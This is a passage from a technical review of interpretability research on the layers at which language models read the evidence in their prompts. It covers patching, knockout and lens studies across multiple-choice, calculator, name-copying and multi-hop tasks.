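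Wiegreffe and colleagues prepared versions of each question with the correct option in different places. They then patched the last token's activations by copying its vector from a version where the answer is, say, B into a run where the answer is A. In Olmo, patches below layer 22 did not change the answer, patches at layers 22 and 23 had a small effect on HellaSwag, and a patch at layer 24 switched the answer. The switch came mainly from layer 24's attention step, and within it from a single head. Layer 24 of 32 is at a fractional depth of 0.75, although the paper refers to middle layers.

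The logit lens showed that the chosen letter is not yet the highest-scoring token at layer 24, and that its score rises most in layers 26 and 29. Attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 separates the right letter's score from the others, while the perceptrons raise the scores of all four letters together. Only one to four of the 32 attention heads in a layer contribute noticeably.

Models need more layers to produce unusual option letters. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, and switched to the letters in the prompt only at layer 29. Qwen did so at layer 23 of 28. A patch that changed the labels from letters to numbers but kept the correct option in the same position also took effect at layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 supplies the correct option's position in the list and layer 29 supplies the symbol at that position.

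If that is right, the upper layers of Olmo do attend to the prompt again, but only to look up a symbol. Blocking all attention in those layers would change the answer, and a researcher might mistakenly conclude that the model still needs the passage.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of analysing models' internals, tests this order of events more directly. In the parcel prompt, the red box is second among A, B and C. Suppose the correct option in another prompt is third among Q, Z and R. If the model stores the place separately from the letter, copying the stored place from the second prompt into the parcel run should produce "C", while copying the stored letter should produce "R". *MIB* reports a search for parts of the vector, at the last token or at the correct letter, that have these effects when copied. On about 100 simple questions, copying the place gave the expected letter 93%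 of the time for Gemma-2, 91% for Llama-3.1 and 100% for Qwen-2.5, each in its best layer. On the school science questions of ARC-Easy, the figures were 88% for Gemma-2 and 84% for Llama-3.1.

The search method learns which part of the vector to copy by optimizing for the predicted result. High scores therefore show that the model has a usable representation of the place, but not whether it also uses something else.

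These results do not show where the model reads a passage. MMLU questions mostly have no passage, yet the letter's score develops in much the same layers on MMLU as on Colors, where the prompt states the answer. The ability to answer with letters also develops separately during training. The base version of Olmo 7B went from near chance to nearly 100% on Colors between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, while it was still poor at harder tests. The last token's vector determines the answer from layer 24 on, so the model must have used the evidence by that layer, perhaps many layers earlier and at the option tokens.

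### Can an option carry its own mark of correctness?

The content gatherers in Chinchilla attend to the text of the correct option, so something must distinguish that option from the others. One candidate is a "correct answer feature", a direction in the vector at the end of each option that encodes how good the option is. If so, the last token would only have to attend to the option with the highest value, and most of the evidence gathering would happen at the options, with very little at the answer position.

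The causal mask limits how much this can explain. If a prompt lists the options before the passage and question, the vectors at "the red box" cannot reflect whether the red box is right. Even in the usual order, if the question is "Which of these boxes is the heaviest?" and each option states a weight, the model has no other weight to compare with option A's when it reaches the end of that option. A model that answers such questions reliably must use another method, for example bringing information about all the options to the last token and comparing them there.

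The model could reduce the second problem by recording, at each option, which one is ahead so far. The comparison would then be complete at the end of the list. This would not help when the question comes after the options.

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) looked for such signals in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, always placing the question before the options. They trained a linear probe on the line break after each option to predict whether the model would go on to choose that option. The probe was weak in early layers and became good in the middle layers. After training on ARC-Easy, it also ranked the options of a colour-copying task perfectly in layers 12 to 27 of Llama and 20 to 35 of Qwen. They also found signs of a tally in the middle layers, where the vectors at the option letters differed according to whether the preceding option was correct.

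A second probe could predict which of the four options the model would choose at the line break after the last option, before the model reached the word "Answer". Wong and colleagues then reassigned the letters without moving the option texts. At the end of the list, the probe still predicted the chosen option's place in the list, but no longer its letter. Close to the answer position, it predicted the letter but not the place. This order, with place before letter, agrees with the findings on Olmo and with *MIB*.

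Probes show only that information is present, so they also patched the correctness direction. Suppose the red box is option B in the clean prompt, and the corrupted prompt swaps the letters so that the red box is A. In the corrupted run, they gave option B, now a wrong box, the correctness value that option B had in the clean run. They also gave the red box, now option A, the value that the wrong option A had in the clean run, and left the rest of these vectors unchanged. A result of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean answer's score.

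| What differs between the prompts | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| letters exchanged, matched by letter | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| texts exchanged, matched by letter | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| letters exchanged, matched by text | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| texts exchanged, matched by text | −0.28 | 0.00 |

Wong and colleagues conclude from the difference between the upper and lower rows that the signal belongs more to the letter than to the text. A simpler explanation is that the signal marks whether an option is correct. The red box is correct in both prompts, so its correctness value is roughly the same in both, and a patch that matches options by their text changes almost nothing. When the patch instead gives a wrong option the correct option's value, the model becomes more likely to choose that option, as this explanation predicts, and in Llama the effect is large.

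A second patching test gave the opposite result. Replacing the part of the vector that encodes the winning option had almost no effect at the line break ending the option list and a strong effect only at the last token before the answer. The winning option can be read from the vector at that line break, but the answer doesn't seem to depend on that copy. The last token may collect the values from each option separately, in which case a change at the line break would leave most of them intact.

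So a correct answer feature probably contributes to the model's answer when the question comes first, more in this Llama model than in Qwen. It can't be the whole mechanism for prompts that put the question or the evidence last. Small models may lack another good mechanism for such prompts, which would fit the poor results that Ok and Lee got with the passage last.

### Typed decision models

An encoder has no causal mask, so each option position can take in the passage, the question and all the other options. Typed decision models use this directly. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) describes them as answering a fixed question about a text without generating any text. The caller sends the text, a question and a set of options, each with a short name and a written description. For a customer's message, one option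 might be "billing", with the description "invoices, payments and refunds". The model returns a probability for every option after a single pass through its layers, so it needs much less computation than a model that writes out an answer.

The first of these models, Jev, came out in September 2026 for routing messages, moderating content and similar jobs. Open models with the same interface, among them Laya and Von, followed within days. Von scores each option at a marker token, as Laya does. With z(i) for the score at marker i, the probability of option i is

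p(i) = exp( z(i)/τ ) / Σ exp( z(j)/τ )

where τ is a constant that adjusts how confident the probabilities are. The marker's vector has to contain everything that counts for or against its option, so here a score of correctness at each option is part of the design.

Azizi and colleagues found that Laya mostly follows an option's name, even though callers state the rule in the description. Deleting every description left the accuracy of one Laya version at about 85% on ordinary classification tasks. On a set of artificial questions whose rule appeared only in the descriptions, replacing meaningful names with "A" and "B" raised its accuracy by 15 points. This happens because the software writes both the name and the description into Laya's input, whereas it writes only the description into Von's. When Azizi and colleagues removed the names from Laya's input, the effect disappeared, and when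 they added names to Von's, it appeared there too.

### Swapping the names inside Laya

These tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues looked inside the model to find where the name reaches the marker. They moved each option's name to the next option's description and left the text, the question and the descriptions unchanged. For a message about a refund, the description "invoices, payments and refunds" might now have the name "technical", while a description of software faults has the name "billing". If the model picks the option named "billing", it has followed the name rather than the description.

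The test set has 951 questions of four kinds: which department should handle a message, which of twelve topics a text is about, which of five hardware failures it describes, and whether its tone is positive, negative or neutral. The released Laya followed the name in 52.7% of the swapped questions and the description in 29.8%. A version that Khan and colleagues had fine-tuned on similar questions followed the name in 58.8% and the description in 33.1%. They ran the internal experiments mainly on the fine-tuned version, using 320 of the test questions, 80 of each kind.

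They then applied attention knockout to the connections from each marker to other tokens. The encoder's 28 layers are numbered 0 to 27.

| Blocked attention | Layers | Name followed after the swap | Accuracy with original names |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 66.9% | 90.3% |
| marker to its option's name | 14 to 17 | 16.2% | 90.0% |
| marker to its option's name | all 28 | 3.8% | 90.6% |
| marker to its option's description | 14 to 17 | 86.2% | 88.4% |
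| marker to the text | all 28 | 64.1% | 90.3% |

Blocking the names in layers 16 to 19 lowered name-following slightly further, to 15.0%, so the reading window for names covers roughly layers 14 to 19. Khan and colleagues had identified the important components on the department and topic questions. On the other two kinds of question, blocking the names in layers 14 to 17 lowered name-following from 75.0% to 19.4% and raised the share of answers that agreed with the description from 23.1% to 77.5%. The block evidently did more than disturb the model, because the answers moved to the option that the description supports.

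With the original names in place, the name and the description point to the same option and either one is enough, so the last column doesn't show that the names are dispensable. Khan and colleagues also deleted the descriptions on all 951 questions. Accuracy was then 83.8% without a block, 61.5% with the names blocked in layers 14 to 17, 46.9% with the block in layers 12 to 19, and 12.7% with the block in all layers, which is below what guessing would give. When the model has only the name, it still moves much of the name's information to the marker in layers outside the main window.

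In Laya, the effect was spread over many heads, whereas in Olmo a single head in layer 24 had most of it. Replacing the output of any one head in Laya with its average lowered name-following by at most 8.8 points. The ten most important heads accounted for 29% of the summed effect of all heads. A head's attention to the name was almost uncorrelated with its importance (0.01 across all 448 heads).

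Training can change a model's answers without stopping its markers from reading the names. Khan and colleagues trained another version on extra copies of the questions in which the names were meaningless strings or preceded the wrong descriptions. This version followed the name in only 11.2% of the 320 swapped questions, but this rose to 55.9% when they blocked its markers from reading the descriptions in layers 14 to 17. The markers still take in the name in those layers, but the description normally outweighs it. In all five versions they tested, blocking was most effective in layers 14 to 17 or 16 to 19.

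### When the markers take over from the names

Activation patching shows more exactly when the transfer happens. The clean run used the original names, and the corrupted run used the swapped ones. Khan and colleagues patched either the markers or the name tokens, and the table gives the restoration ratio for the correct option's lead.

| Patched after layer | Markers, department and topic | Names, department and topic | Markers, failure and tone | Names, failure and tone |
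|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 17 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Up to layer 12, repairing the names fixes nearly everything, while repairing the markers has no effect because they still take in information from the wrong names in later layers. The two repairs work equally well at layer 16, a fractional depth of about 0.6, and repairing the names helps less and less after that.

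The decline is gradual. After layer 16, repairing the name tokens still restores more than half of the lead, so the markers must still be collecting information from the name in later layers. After layer 20, the repair restores about a fifth, and after layer 24, nothing. Reading of the names in Laya therefore ends around three quarters of the way up the encoder, and no later layer rereads them in a way that affects the choice. As in the test that swapped Italy for France, the late layers could still attend to a plausible alternative, but it did not change the outcome.

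### Why the markers can do without the passage

In the last row of the knockout table, the markers still work without direct access to the text in the encoder, so the text's content must reach them another way.

The option tokens most likely collect the information from the passage. Laya is bidirectional, so the words of "billing: invoices, payments and refunds" can attend to the customer's message in every layer. By layer 14, their vectors may already reflect how well the option fits the message, and the marker would then get this information along with the option's name and description. The question tokens could pass on information from the passage in the same way. Khan and colleagues also view the option tokens as carrying information from the passage, but they report no run that blocks these tokens from attending to it, so the layers in which the information reaches the options are unknown.

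The other possible route runs through the two mixing layers after the encoder. In the first of these layers, the markers give 19.2% of their attention to the text. But accuracy only fell from 90.3% to 89.4% when Khan and colleagues skipped both layers and scored the encoder's output directly. This alone doesn't rule the route out, because the mixing layers might matter only when the normal path is blocked, and nobody skipped them and blocked the text in the same run.

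In the experiment without descriptions, only the names distinguished the options. Blocking the names in all encoder layers reduced accuracy to 12.7%, even though the mixing layers still had free access to the name tokens. If these layers could not recover the name, they probably did not recover the passage either.

The name swap can't show at which layers Laya reads the customer's message, because the message is the same in the clean and corrupted runs. Copying the message tokens' vectors from one run to the other restored almost nothing at any layer, which would be expected whether or not the model was still reading them. The window at layers 14 to 19 shows when information about an option's name reaches its marker. The evidence tokens, in the sense used for the parcel question, are in the message, so a test of when the model reads them would have to change the message.

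### Nine failed predictions

Khan and colleagues wrote down twelve numerical predictions before running the experiments, and nine failed. They had expected the markers to read the names early, in layers 0 to 7, but blocking attention there lowered name-following by at most 0.6 points, while blocks in layers 16 and above lowered it by up to 51.9. They also wrongly expected the block on the text to do more damage than any block on the options, ten heads to account for at least half of the total effect, and removing the mixing layers to lower accuracy by more than 30 points. One of the three correct predictions was that the markers' states would become sufficient between layers 10 and 16.

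The failed predictions show that general knowledge of encoders was a poor guide to where this one reads, which is a reason not to apply its layer numbers to another model. They don't weaken the measurements. No third party recorded when the predictions were made, so readers have to trust that they came before the measurements.

All 951 questions are synthetic. One language model wrote the texts and labelled them in a second pass, and a different model agreed with 94 to 99% of the labels, depending on the set. All the knockout and patching results come from one architecture. The inputs are also short, averaging 101 tokens, which could matter for the passage in particular. In 18 of Laya's 28 layers, a token can attend only to the 64 tokens on either side of it. That covers most of a short message, but in a long document many option tokens couldn't attend to the evidence in those layers and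 would have to collect it in the other ten.

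## The case that late layers still read the evidence

The best support for the view that late layers still read the evidence comes from questions where the model only has to copy a word or number from its input. If this view is right, changing the vectors of the evidence tokens or blocking attention to those tokens should still change the answer, even in layers well above the middle.

### A calculator with the wrong number

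Kawada and Kellis examined what models do with a result that somebody else supplies. In their main test, a model gets a short calculation such as 4 × 28 + 15, usually followed by a remark like "For reference, my calculator showed 137." The model must reply with only a number. The right answer is 127, so the remark is misleading, but they still treat the shown value as evidence and trace its path through the model.

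A model that answers 137 may have made that mistake without the remark's influence. They therefore had each model solve every problem 48 times without the remark, sampling with some randomness, and used half of these attempts to find its most common wrong answer. They also chose control values, which are wrong numbers that the model never gave, about as far from the right answer as that mistake and with the same relation to the right answer's last digit. If a model's most common wrong answer in the example were 137, 117 would be a suitable control.

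The outcome measure is the margin

M = log p(favourite mistake) − log p(right answer)

in natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat. For Llama-3.1-8B, Kawada and Kellis used 108 problems that they had selected for disagreement in the model's behaviour. M averaged 9.95 when the remark contained the favourite mistake, 2.09 when it contained the control value and 2.99 when there was no remark. The mistake is ahead of the right answer even when nobody suggests it, and the remark makes its lead much larger. The patching experiment traces the difference of 7.86 nats between showing the mistake and showing the control.

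### Where the shown value hands over

The experiment starts from the run in which the remark contains the favourite mistake. At one layer, it replaces either the vector at the shown value or the vector at the answer position with its counterpart from the control run. The table gives the margins for Llama-3.1-8B and the percentage of the 7.86 nats that each patch removes.

| Patched at layer | M, shown value patched | Effect removed | M, answer position patched | Effect removed |
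|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2.16 to 2.37 | 96 to 99% | 9.97 | 0% |
| 23 | 4.76 | 66% | 9.07 | 11% |
| 26 | 8.26 | 22% | 6.78 | 40% |
| 31 | 9.65 | 4% | 3.36 | 84% |

The range in the first row holds for every layer up to 17. Through those layers, changing the number at its own position works about as well as changing it in the prompt. Over more than ten layers after that, this position loses influence while the answer position gains it. The curves cross at layer 25.25 of 32, which gives the handoff depth of 79%. Patching any token before the shown value had exactly zero effect on the margin at every layer, as the causal mask requires.

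In Qwen3-8B, tested on 60 problems, the curves cross near layer 29 of 36, at 81% of the depth. The handoff is more abrupt than in Llama. Replacing the shown value remained fully effective through layer 28 but was no longer effective by layer 34. The fractional depths agree well between the two models, but the layer numbers do not carry over. When Kawada and Kellis applied Llama's band, layers 20 to 28, to Qwen, the probability of the answer moved in the wrong direction.

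The logit lens shows a similar pattern in Llama. When the remark contained the favourite mistake, that mistake's average log rank at the answer position fell from 4.08 at layer 22 to 0.024 at layer 32 (a log rank of 0 means first place).

Patching the answer position made the right answer overtake the mistake in only 19% of the Llama problems, whichever layer was patched, and the median layer for these reversals was 30.5. This low rate is weak evidence against late reading, because the margin favours the mistake on average even in the control run. A perfect replacement of the model's state would therefore still leave the mistake ahead in many problems. The change in the margin is a fairer measure, and at layer 31 it is 84% of the full effect.

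### Why a finished result can arrive late

These findings seem to contradict the studies of addition, in which Llama-3-8B needed no attention above layer 17. But layer 17 is also the last layer at which replacing the calculator's number is fully effective. In closely related models with the same number of layers, the numbers to be added have all arrived by the point where a ready-made result is only beginning to leave its position.

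The two findings may differ because the tasks leave different amounts of work after reading. The model still has to compute a sum, whereas a head in layer 25 can raise the score of a finished result. If so, each finding is correct for its kind of evidence, but neither establishes the depth at which models read evidence in general.

The parcel question probably falls in between. "Red" is close to an answer, but the model still has to match it with "the red box" and then with the letter B. If the question came without options and the model could answer "red", the calculator experiment would be a much better guide. Even then, the cases would differ because the model can work out its own answer instead of using the calculator's number, but it can get the parcel's location only from the passage.

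In a further test, Kawada and Kellis kept the value in the same place in the sentence but attributed it to an unrelated problem. Llama then gave that value as its answer on 33.1% of 133 problems, down from 85.7%. The number was just as easy to reach as before, so the model must also be using the fact that it is presented as a proposed answer to this question. In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, the unrelated number gained 1.49 nats at the answer position and the proposed answer only 0.18, which Kawada and Kellis take as a sign that Qwen often suppresses proposed answers.

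### Blocking the path to the shown value

Kawada and Kellis also tested the reading itself with attention knockout. In Llama, they stopped every later token from attending to the shown value in layers 20 to 28. The log-probability of the favourite mistake fell from −0.58 to −2.01. Without any remark it was −2.90. With

share removed = (unblocked − blocked) / (unblocked − no remark)

the block in these nine layers removed 1.43/2.32, or about 62%, of what the remark had added. Blocking attention to randomly chosen tokens of the question changed the log-probability by only 0.005. When they blocked the shown value in all layers, the log-probability fell to −3.55, below its level without a remark. A block that wide evidently does some damage of its own, and they left it out of their estimate.

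They repeated the test at 62 to 88% of the depth in seven models and report that the block removed 0.39 to 0.71 of the remark's effect. The main text gives this range for all seven, but according to the appendix, the remark had too little effect on two of them, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3-14B, to calculate a meaningful share. Only three of the estimates differ clearly from zero. In Qwen3-8B, the block removed 3.41 times as much as the remark had added, so it must have disturbed more than the path from the shown value. The late band matters in several models, but its exact share is well established in only a few.

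The result also depends on which tokens' attention the researchers block. Early layers mattered more than layers 20 to 28 when they blocked attention to the number from all later tokens, but less when they blocked it only from the answer position. Both patterns appeared again on 120 new problems, where blocking the answer position's attention to the number in early layers lowered the log-probability by only 0.043, an effect indistinguishable from that of blocking random tokens. The answer position therefore reads the number late, while tokens in between take some information from it much earlier. Kawada and Kellis suggest that early attention spreads the value over many later positions.

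That explanation is hard to reconcile with the patching results. Replacing the number at layer 17 removes nearly the whole effect, which it should not do if the lower layers had already copied "137" to other tokens, from which it later reached the answer position. Perhaps the information that spreads early is the same in both prompts, such as the fact that a calculator has proposed a result, and the number itself spreads later. The patching experiment would not detect this early step because it compares two prompts that both contain a proposed result. It is also possible that the early copies contain the number but later reading overrides them.

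### A solution with thirteen tokens

The late band had much less influence when the proposed answer was long. In another test, the model had to solve a system of linear equations and saw a complete solution, such as x = [0, 3, 8], that a solver had supposedly reported. The answer was thirteen tokens long, and the model copied it through a long answer frame already in its input. Blocking attention to the original solution in the late band removed only 0.025 of the effect in Llama and 0.240 in Qwen3-8B.

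Kawada and Kellis attribute this to later copies, which give the model other places to read from. The Qwen results partly fit this explanation. The block was twice as effective for systems with two unknowns as for those with three. The average of 0.240 combines a drastic effect on 48% of the problems with very little effect on the rest.

The weak effect doesn't show at which depth the model reads, because late layers may be reading the copies. But it limits what one can conclude from the calculator test, where the number appears once and the answer is short. Real documents often state an important fact several times, so blocking a single sentence could leave the answer unchanged even if late layers depended heavily on the document as a whole.

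### Copying a name in Qwen3-8B

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, used a task with no calculation. They gave Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, prompts such as "Here is a fact: Einstein is my friend" and asked for the friend's name. They used five prompt templates and 100 well-known names, half one token long and half two. They counted a copy as exact if the name from the prompt appeared within the next twelve tokens. They also recorded answers that identify the right person in other words, such as "Albert" for "Einstein".

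To find out which layers are sufficient, they let the model access the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. In the first run, they process the prompt with the real name up to the start of the window and save the vector at the name. In the second, they replace the name with a different word, insert the saved vector in its place at the start of the window, continue to the window's end and save the vector at the last position. In the third, they insert this second vector into a fresh run of the prompt with the different word and let the model finish. The surrounding tokens cannot attend to the name in any run, so the last position has to collect it inside the window.

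Windows in the first half of the network never produced the right person. Those in the second half often did, and the best 12-layer windows almost always did. With 8-layer windows, the success rate peaked around layer 20, collapsed around layer 24 and partly recovered towards the end. With 12-layer windows, it was highest near the end of the network. He and colleagues conclude that two separate groups of layers extract the name, one shortly after the middle and one at the end, with a weaker region between them.

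They tested whether the model needs attention to the name by removing it in eight layers at a time. They set the attention weights on the name to zero after the softmax, so the blocked attention did not move to other tokens as it does in the usual knockout. Removal caused few or no errors in the first half of the layers but many in the second half, with the highest error rates again in the same two groups. Near layer 24, removal did almost no harm in four of the five templates.

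The agreement between the two tests is good evidence that this model copies names in its upper half. The sufficiency test used only one-token names and four of the templates. Before running it, He and colleagues removed the cases in which the model gave a wrong name or garbled text once the surrounding tokens could no longer attend to the name, so the result applies only to prompts where direct reading can work.

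### What the lower half contributes

The first half of the network also contributes. In the test above, layers outside the window could not attend to the name's position. When He and colleagues let them attend to it again, the success rate generally rose, even though the position now held a different word. Windows near the top of the network gained most, and the collapse disappeared.

This is surprising, since the wrong word should compete with the right one. He and colleagues infer that early layers must attend to the position so that later ones can extract the name from it. The lower half of the model would then help locate the answer, and the upper half would retrieve it. A less specific explanation is that cutting off early attention puts the model in an abnormal state, as it did in the arithmetic studies, and restoring that attention returns the model to normal.

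The surrounding tokens matter as well. He and colleagues blocked these tokens from attending to the name but left the last position's attention intact, so the model could still read every token of the name directly. Almost half of its answers now referred to the right person in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell" and "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". On two of the templates, the model also made many outright errors, such as answering "Mouse" when the name was "Nobel" and "mouse" was another word in the list.

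In these two templates, the last position had begun to attend much less to the name in the late layers. When He and colleagues restored that attention to its original strength, nearly all answers named the right person again. Letting the surrounding tokens attend to the name in just two layers also helped considerably, whether those were layers 5 and 6, 12 and 13, or 19 and 20. It worked most consistently at layers 5 and 6.

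He and colleagues tested whether the surrounding tokens had stored the name, so that the model could read it from them, by stopping the last position from attending to the name itself. Almost every answer was then wrong, so these tokens mainly guide later attention. More answers were correct, however, when the prompt added a fitting description after the name, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein". A wrong description did not help, and neither did "a human", which is true of everyone on the list.

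The calculator experiment may have the same structure. Early attention from other tokens would mark the number as a proposed result, and the answer position would collect the number itself later. This would explain why blocking early attention matters when the block applies to all later tokens, and why replacing the number at layer 17 is still fully effective. But nobody has run the two kinds of test on the same prompts, and the name study covers only one model.

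### Evidence in a long text

The prompts so far are short. Sainath's *When Long Contexts Break Logic* uses a test closer to reading a document. Instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-2 answer yes-or-no questions from LogicBench about whether a conclusion follows from given premises. Long irrelevant text surrounds the premises.

Models often prefer one of these words regardless of the evidence, and that preference can change when the prompt gets longer. To isolate the influence of the evidence, Sainath subtracts the preference the model shows on a control prompt, which has the same length, format and irrelevant text but lacks the content of the premises. In all three models, this influence was close to zero in early layers and rose sharply only in late ones.

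The correction matters because many apparent failures of reasoning were due to a bias in choosing between "yes" and "no". Adjusting the decision rule raised accuracy to between 0.83 and 0.93 on several types of inference when the model had the relevant premises. The size of the adjustment needed depended on whether the premises were at the beginning, middle or end of the text, or spread through it.

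The result fits late reading, and it comes from a task in which the premises do not directly state the answer. But it shows when the premises begin to influence the decision, which may be many layers after the model has read them. A model could collect both premises by the middle layers, combine them over the next few, and favour "yes" or "no" only near the final layer.

### Guessing first and refining later

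*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes the same late rise for predictions in general, using the tuned lens on GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. In the first layer of Pythia, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most common tokens of English text, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced roughly 80% of these early predictions. Determiners such as "the" first became the top-ranked tokens around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so around layer 20.

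Gupta and colleagues suggest that this "guess-then-refine" pattern arises because early layers have not yet gathered enough context, so the safest guess is a common word. The pattern doesn't seem to come from the lens. When they trained a lens in which the word "the" counted a thousand times less, it was still the second most frequent guess in Pythia's early layers.

They then looked at tasks with a fixed set of answers, including MMLU exam questions and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Each prompt contained four worked examples. The valid answers moved into the top ranks within about the first half of the network, so that A, B, C and D ranked highest on MMLU. The later layers chose among them. In Pythia, the top-ranked letter kept changing from layer to layer on MMLU, while on the reviews "positive" was ahead on average until the last layer.

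An activation-patching experiment supports this division. Gupta and colleagues took the vector at the answer position from a film-review prompt and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an exam question. The model still answered with a letter when they inserted the vector in early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it beyond a transition zone. The tuned lens predicted the position of this zone well in GPT2-XL, Pythia and Llama2-7B, but failed in Llama3-8B, partly because words outside the answer set, such as "neutral", remained among the top candidates.

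In this experiment, the upper layers could still attend to the exam question and its four letters, but they did not replace "positive" with one of them. At least the type of answer is fixed at the answer position by then, much as the middle-layer view would predict. But Gupta and colleagues counted only which set the answer belonged to, so the patch does not show when the evidence for a particular option arrives.

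The late choice under the lens does not show this either, because the letter can be determined before it has the highest score, as it was in Olmo. Guess-then-refine is therefore only weak evidence for late reading.

### Gradual transport or a second reading

A supporter of the middle-layer view can accept all the measurements from the calculator experiment and still object to the conclusion. The handoff depth is the point where two curves cross, and reading may have begun long before it. In Llama, the shown value starts to lose control after layer 17, just above the middle. If its content then moves gradually over the next ten layers, the curves will cross near layer 25 even though the upper layers are only completing that transfer, not rereading the evidence.

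Despite this reply, the strong form of the view, that the upper layers do not use the evidence tokens, still fails. Replacing the shown value at layer 23, 72% of the way through the model, still removes two thirds of the value's effect. That can happen only if layers above 23 take in information from the value's position, directly or through other tokens.

The reply is more convincing on whether late layers revisit the evidence. In Kawada and Kellis's patching experiments, giving the answer position the control run's vector at layer 26 still leaves a final margin of 6.78, well above the control's 2.09. The remaining layers must have brought back about 60% of the effect from other positions. But if the answer position keeps its own vector and only the shown value changes, the margin loses just 22%. So the late layers can collect the number again, but in the normal run the answer position already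 holds most of what they would collect. Even at layer 31, patching the answer position leaves 1.27 nats of the effect, which must arrive through attention in the final layer. Replacing the shown value at that depth changes only 0.30 nats, so much of what arrives this late probably comes from copies at other tokens.

Gradual transport explains the name-copying results less well. A single transfer spread over many layers should not have a gap in the middle, but Qwen3-8B has one near layer 24. Blocking the name in the last group of layers also causes many errors, even though the group around layer 20 could already have read it. This is the closest these studies come to showing that a correct answer depends on a second reading. It is unclear what the last group adds. It might supply the exact tokens of a name whose owner the model has already identified, since He and colleagues found that these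 two steps can occur separately, or it might strengthen a copy that is still too weak to determine the output.

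## The case that reading depth varies with task, training and architecture

Suppose the passage takes two sentences to locate the parcel: "The parcel is in the red box. The red box is in the cellar. Where is the parcel?" The word "cellar" is now evidence, but the question doesn't point to it. A head can pick it out only with a query that matches the second sentence, and the model can't build that query until it has retrieved the fact that the parcel is in the red box. On the third view, no fixed layer ends the reading because a layer can fetch a fact only after earlier layers have determined which fact to fetch.

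The work that comes after the reading matters too. Say the reading position has identified the red box after layer b, and the model needs c further layers to turn "cellar" into an answer. In a model with L layers, the reading layer ℓ then has to satisfy

b < ℓ ≤ L − c

Extra steps before the reading raise b and move the reading to later layers, while extra steps afterwards raise c and move it to earlier ones. This fits the Llama results, where numbers that still had to be added arrived at earlier layers than a ready-made result.

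A decoder may be able to avoid the wait because the tokens of the second sentence can attend to the first. The vector at "cellar" may therefore already encode that the parcel is there before the question begins, in which case the answer position would need only one read. But the passage tokens cannot attend to the question, so the model would have to join many pairs of facts that the question does not need.

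### When the second fact comes from memory

The order of steps is easiest to see in models that learned the facts during training. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) examines models trained on questions that chain up to four facts. Intervening on the result of the first step had its strongest effect in layer 1, intervening on the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and the results of later steps mattered in still higher layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar changeover at layer 5 of its model, where the final answer begins to rise in the logit lens.

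*Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that the final answer became readable at the last token in the mid-upper layers for 71 to 86% of the questions the models answered correctly and 33 to 65% of those they got wrong.

Shi also used two-fact questions to test how late the intermediate result can arrive. Shi replaced the vector at the last token of the phrase that describes the intermediate entity, such as a country, with one that encodes the right entity, and repeated this at different layers. Without the replacement, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B completed 3 to 6% of the questions correctly. The replacement was most effective in roughly the lowest third of the layers (2 to 10, 0 to 10 and 6 to 12 respectively), where accuracy reached 20 to 26%. When the result arrives in a later layer, too few layers seem to remain for the next step, as the upper limit on ℓ implies.

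In all these experiments, the model takes the second fact from its weights, so the results show that a chain of steps can use up layers, but not that it makes the model read a passage in later layers.

### Attention to the dependent paragraph

In *AttentionRetriever*, Fu, Do and colleagues (2026) used MuSiQue, a dataset of questions built from two to four simpler ones. For example, to find a city's population in the year of its great fire, one must first find the year. The text contains a separate paragraph answering each subquestion, mixed in with irrelevant paragraphs.

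They gave documents and questions to Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B and scored every paragraph in every layer:

score(p) = max over tokens j in p and question tokens i of the average of w(i, j) over heads

Fu and colleagues then ranked the paragraphs by score and recorded the average rank of the right paragraph for each subquestion. The right paragraphs ranked near the top in only some layers, mostly in the second half of the network. The paragraph for the first subquestion, which depends on no other subquestion, ranked better in earlier layers, while those for the second, third and fourth ranked better in later layers. The researchers identified this shift in all three models from smooth curves fitted to the ranks.

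The attention does point to useful text. A search tool built from the best-ranking layers had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.55 on six collections of long documents. Scoring sentences by ordinary text embeddings instead lowered the average to 0.45.

The third view predicts this order, but it could have a simpler cause. The first paragraph usually shares a name with the question, so a head that matches words can find it without reasoning. The dependent paragraphs share fewer words with the question, and heads that match by meaning may be in later layers. Ruling this out would require changing the first fact and checking whether later attention moves to a different paragraph. Fu and colleagues measured only attention weights, so their results also don't show whether the answer depends on these late reads.

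### Removing the linking fact

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models on two-step MuSiQue questions, in which one passage supplies the link (for example, the parcel is in the red box) and another supplies the final fact (the red box is in the cellar). They measured how strongly each model preferred the supported answer to a substitute, and how much two kinds of intervention reduced this preference.

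First, they removed one of the passages. Second, they kept both passages and weakened only what the answer position takes directly from one of them, which in each layer is the part of the attention output that comes from that passage's own tokens. Information that had reached other tokens the answer position reads, such as the question tokens, was still available. The table gives the fall in nats.

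| Intervention | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
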